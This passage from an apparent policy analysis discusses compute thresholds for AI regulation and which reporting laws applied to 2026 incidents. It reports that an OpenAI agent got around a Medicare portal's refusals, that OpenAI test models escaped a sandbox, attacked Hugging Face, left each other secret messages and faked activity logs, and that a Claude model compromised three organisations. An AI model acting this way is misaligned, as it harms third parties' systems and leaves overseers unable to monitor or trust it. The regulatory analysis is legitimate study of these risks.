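The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP for large developers, which would match the EU's threshold. Anthropic expects the change to affect it more than most of its competitors because it believes its training is more efficient. That makes the recommendation more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals.

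Whether the threshold should rise or fall is less obvious in the longer term. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while evidence that the covered models are safe, or many smaller companies crossing the threshold, would be a reason to raise it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that regulators should be able to revise thresholds quickly. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, although the recent evidence favours lowering it.

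Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures. This would keep the regulator's workload manageable. However, a model does not become safer because better ones appear. If the top tenth of models could attack a power grid one year and the top half could do so the next, a rule covering the top tenth would still cover only a tenth. Developers would also find it harder to predict whether they would be covered.

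### Letting a regulator choose

The EU's power to designate models below its compute threshold suits distilled models and others that are more capable than their training compute suggests. California lawmakers considered a weaker provision for SB 53, under which the attorney general would have reported to the legislature if smaller developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk. According to CSIS, they later abandoned it.

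Designation depends on someone noticing the danger. The regulator may not hear of a small company's model until after its release, which is too late if anyone can download it. Designation therefore works better alongside an automatic trigger than in place of one.

### Testing what models can do

Capability tests measure danger much more directly than training compute does. A law could, for example, impose stricter duties on the developer of any model that can break into a well-secured network, regardless of how the model was trained. The Code of Practice already calls for companies to define their own capability tiers.

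*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* opposes using tests as the main trigger because they cannot cover every risk. A poor test can also miss an ability that a skilled user would find. The usual answer is to use compute to select which models to test, then use the results to choose their safeguards. But the tests cannot catch dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold. If half of all dangerous models do, even perfect tests will find only the other half.

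Loss could improve the first filter. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies use it to help set common limits on the pace of development. A more efficient training method lowers loss even when compute stays the same, so a limit based on loss would not become outdated the way a compute limit does. Researchers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after its main training. The main weakness of loss is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, and Kaplan thinks a complete system would need to make up for this.

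### Covering companies instead of models

In a proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan use research spending to determine which companies to regulate, which avoids the question of how much compute a dangerous model needs. Those companies' duties would apply to efficient or distilled models as well as giant ones.

A single training run now reveals little about a leading developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At a third of that speed, OpenAI's 2025 chips could perform about 1.8 × 10^28 operations in a year, so training a model at the American threshold would use about half a percent of that capacity. The rest goes to serving customers, running experiments and training other models,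 and some of that work could be dangerous too.

A spending test would miss a small company that distilled a leading model cheaply, or a university that published a dangerous biological model, and it could include a large company whose research budget went mainly to self-driving cars. A Michigan bill tries to reach cheaper models by covering developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million on all their models over 12 months. CSIS thinks the aim was to include models like DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million.

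For the leading companies, a spending test fits the evidence from 2026 better than a compute threshold, because there are few such companies and they would find it harder to shrink their budgets than a single training run. Regulators would still need the power to designate dangerous models made outside those companies.

### Data that would settle the dispute

Regulators need to know every major model's total training compute, including the compute used for reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, and its score on the same independent test of a dangerous ability. They could then count how many dangerous models fall below any given compute threshold. If almost none fell below the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, that threshold would be a good first filter. If many did, Hooker's objection would apply to any fixed threshold that regulators could realistically enforce.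 The AI Act's documentation rules already cover training compute, and the UK AI Security Institute has suitable cyber tests.

Knowing how long a dangerous ability takes to reach models trained with less compute would also help. If a model trained with more than 10^26 operations can break into a secure network three years before any model trained with less than 10^25 can, governments have time to prepare and revise the law. A gap of six months would give them very little. Regulators should record whether each smaller model learned from a larger one, because if it did, rules that stop companies from training on larger models' outputs could slow the spread.

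Evaluators should repeat the tests with different budgets for using the model, such as $100, $10,000 and $1 million. If a smaller model can match a larger one at a price criminals can afford, training compute alone is a poor guide to danger.

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun publishing curves that show how their models' loss has fallen over time. These curves make the two companies' progress easier to compare, but they cover only the first stage of training, so regulators would still need test results from finished models.

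## Which laws applied to the AI agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The incidents injured nobody and did little damage, so they resemble the near-miss version of the grid attack. They can show which laws require someone to report a near miss, and how soon. The two best-documented cases are an OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian government portal and an attack by OpenAI models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

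### The Medicare portal

On June 18 (June 19 in Canberra), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent got around the refusals. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on emails and text messages the government released to parliament.

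The agent reached aggregate health statistics, internal file names, and parts of the portal's program files and settings. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or login credentials. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026).

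OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The company began looking for such behaviour after the Hugging Face attack, so without that attack it might never have noticed what happened in Australia.

On September 10 OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at a public address for security tips. The agency's staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. The government told the public on September 24.

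### Why Australia's data-breach law set no deadline

Australia's notifiable data breach scheme, part of the Privacy Act, requires an organisation to tell the privacy regulator and the people affected when someone gains access to personal information it holds and serious harm is likely. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) counted 89 breaches that Services Australia reported under the scheme in 2024–25.

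If OpenAI's account is right, the scheme did not apply to the Medicare breach, because the agent reached no personal information. Even if the agent had reached some, the duty to report would have fallen on Services Australia, which held the records. The agency could not have reported a breach it did not know about, and the scheme set no deadline for OpenAI to tell the agency.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which runs the scheme, does not appear to have said whether the breach was notifiable. After hackers attacked the prescription company MediSecure in 2024, in a case that involved personal data, the OAIC announced that it had received a notification and begun preliminary inquiries (OAIC, 2024). This time, the Australian government was alarmed because an agent had been told no and carried on, which the scheme does not address.

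Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and complained directly to its chief executive, Sam Altman. The government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that an OpenAI executive, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in October and described new controls on agents.

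The government now plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. The Medicare breach suggests that a reporting duty in that law should apply to any developer whose agent breaks into a system, whatever kind of data the agent reaches, and should name an office that reads its messages around the clock.

### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safety filters switched off. The models were meant to stay in an isolated environment but reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

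Hugging Face detected the intruder and shut it out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had not yet established whether customer or partner data was affected. It had told law enforcement about the incident but did not know who was responsible.

OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that the attacker was a group of its own models, and said its security team had noticed the unusual activity internally. But Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when it contacted the company about revoking credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other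 services, and said it was notifying the owners.

This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that potential victims need strong defences of their own. Hugging Face caught the attack before its source did, partly by using AI to sort through security alerts. It also ran into the problem Narayanan and Kapoor warn about when developers restrict models. Commercial AI services refused to analyse the attacker's commands because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from a criminal, so Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download.

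### Whether the GDPR required a report

The GDPR's breach rules apply even if no human carried out the attack. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) explains that the definition of a personal data breach depends on the security failure and its consequences, not on who or what caused them. If the models reached personal data covered by the GDPR, Hugging Face probably had to notify an authority within the usual 72 hours, though it could have sent the details later.

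Neither company's July statements establish whether that happened. Internal datasets may contain names or email addresses, but credentials that one computer uses to log in to another may not relate to any person. The four accounts on other services raise the same question for the businesses that run them. No data-protection authority appears to have said publicly whether anyone had to report.

The GDPR would have required OpenAI to notify a data-protection authority only if the incident had exposed personal data for which OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to notify, even though it knew the most about why the attack happened. The victim may have had to notify an authority within 72 hours.

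### The AI Act and the Commission's questions

The AI Act puts the duty to report on the developer. But its definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, and the Hugging Face attack is hard to fit into that definition. HSF Kramer thought in July that whether the attack qualified would depend on facts still under investigation. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, goes further and asks for a report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

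OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act, according to the title of a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. But the Chinese business news service Yicai (2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if the notice followed the post. Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively, although in July it could not yet enforce the duty to report.

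On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had compromised three organisations during tests, after a misunderstanding about whether the test environment was connected to the internet. By October, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their incidents. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

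In November, Uuk reported that the Commission was asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It was also asking about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are the right questions for a regulator worried about the next incident, and the Commission could ask them even if no one had been injured. But if it still had to ask the companies for the number of incidents, it knew very little four months after the attack.

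The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that it excludes both companies' incidents from the Act. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. That argument seems strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, because it was already OpenAI's flagship. It is weaker for the other model OpenAI described, a research prototype the company never intended to release. If the exemption covers both, the Act will not apply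 to the stage of development at which these incidents happened.

### California's answer

California has given the clearest official answer. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

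Nobody was hurt, so the only part of the definition in California's AI law that could apply was the part about a model deceiving its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

That exclusion may not cover this incident, because it applies to an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. In late August, after the hearing, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an outside review of the incident. According to Mission Local's account of the review, agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving a developer to avoid its monitoring. The state would also have to find that this showed a materially higher catastrophic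 risk, but its August answer should not be treated as final.

The Medicare breach does not seem to qualify either, since it hurt nobody and OpenAI has not described any deception of its own staff. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. That will never be tested because the bill was vetoed, and Wiener has an obvious interest in defending a bill he wrote. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would be a more promising fix because it does not require an injury.

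OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has asked California to strengthen SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect their systems better. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack.

### Crimes without a criminal

Prosecutors would have had an obvious case against a person who broke into the Medicare portal or Hugging Face. When an AI agent does it, they have to find a human with the required state of mind. HSF Kramer points out that the basic British hacking offence requires someone to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. OpenAI told its models to hack within a test environment, but says nobody at the company foresaw the attack on Hugging Face.

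The law firm Sparke Helmore expects Australian prosecutors to have similar trouble proving intent when a model acts outside its instructions. An official inquiry was due to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026).

A civil claim is easier to imagine. Hugging Face had to rebuild parts of its system, replace credentials and hire outside investigators, and a court could ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care to contain its models. HSF Kramer also raises the possibility, which courts have not tested, of holding a company responsible for its agent as an employer is for an employee, regardless of what managers knew. A claim for Hugging Face's costs would be far smaller than the harm that a similar escape could do.

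### The duties side by side

| Regime | Trigger | Duty to notify | The 2026 incidents | Available remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's notifiable data breach scheme | Access to personal information, with serious harm likely | The organisation that holds the information tells the regulator and those affected | Medicare: probably no duty; no statement from the regulator | Regulator can investigate and seek penalties |
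| GDPR | Breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The organisation responsible for the data tells an authority within 72 hours | Hugging Face: unresolved | Orders, fines and compensation |
| AI Act | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | The developer tells the AI Office "without undue delay"; within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code | Hugging Face: OpenAI reportedly gave notice; whether the Act required it is unresolved | Evaluation, restriction or recall of the model; fines |
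| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident, in most cases involving death or injury | The developer tells the state within 15 days | Hugging Face: no duty, according to the state; Medicare: probably none | Fine of up to $1 million for a large developer that fails to report |

Whether the two privacy laws apply depends on the kind of data an intruder reaches. An agent that copied a list of patients would probably trigger them, while one that learned how to take over the server might not. The AI laws cover the model's behaviour and place the duty on the company best able to explain it, but both still mostly apply only after someone has been harmed. Only the EU's voluntary Code of Practice has a deadline suited to an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

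### How much time a reporting law would save

The Medicare dates allow an estimate of what a better reporting duty would have achieved. The breach happened on June 19, Canberra time. OpenAI had documented it by August 12, 54 days later, and sent its email 29 days after that, a total of 83 days after the breach.

Suppose that the law had given OpenAI 72 hours from August 12. The agency would have heard on August 15 instead of September 10, a gain of 26 days. California's ordinary 15-day limit would have saved 14. Either would have been worth having, because the portal had a weakness that someone else might have exploited in the meantime. But neither touches the 54 days before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. (It may have found out somewhat before August 12, in which case a deadline would have saved more.)

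Reducing that longer delay requires developers to monitor their agents while the agents are working. The monitoring rule that OpenAI requested from California is therefore more important than a shorter reporting deadline. Article 55 of the AI Act already gives the Commission a basis for asking about monitoring, unless the research exemption applies.

According to Mission Local, OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in the Hugging Face case as early as May, about two months before the attack became public. A duty to report incidents that have caused serious harm would not have applied at that point, but a duty to investigate strange behaviour by a model in training might have.

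### How much a few mild cases can prove

The public knows about most of these few incidents because the companies chose to disclose them. But Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, and Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed. KQED noted in July that other leading developers' silence did not mean they had had no similar incidents. Nobody outside the companies knows what fraction of such break-ins developers notice, or what fraction of those they disclose, but if both were half, there would be four break-ins for every one made public.

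Comparing the developers by their disclosures would be a mistake, because a company that searches billions of old runs will find more incidents than a company that doesn't look. Such comparisons could also discourage developers from searching. A law requiring every developer to look for incidents and report them would remove some of the disadvantage of being candid.

OpenAI set limits on even the outside evidence. METR and Redwood Research examined 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, and agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Their findings are more useful for establishing what the agents did than whether the company had ignored warnings.

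The incidents are also weak evidence of whether any of these laws could prevent a catastrophe. The agents were trying to get statistics or test answers, and stopped far short of serious damage. An attacker trying to black out a region would hide better and might finish sooner. In the British government's December test, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours to get through a well-secured network, so a developer could meet a 72-hour deadline and still send its report more than two days after the blackout began. A prompt report of a near miss could help the next grid operator, but only if a near miss happens before a successful attack and someone notices it.
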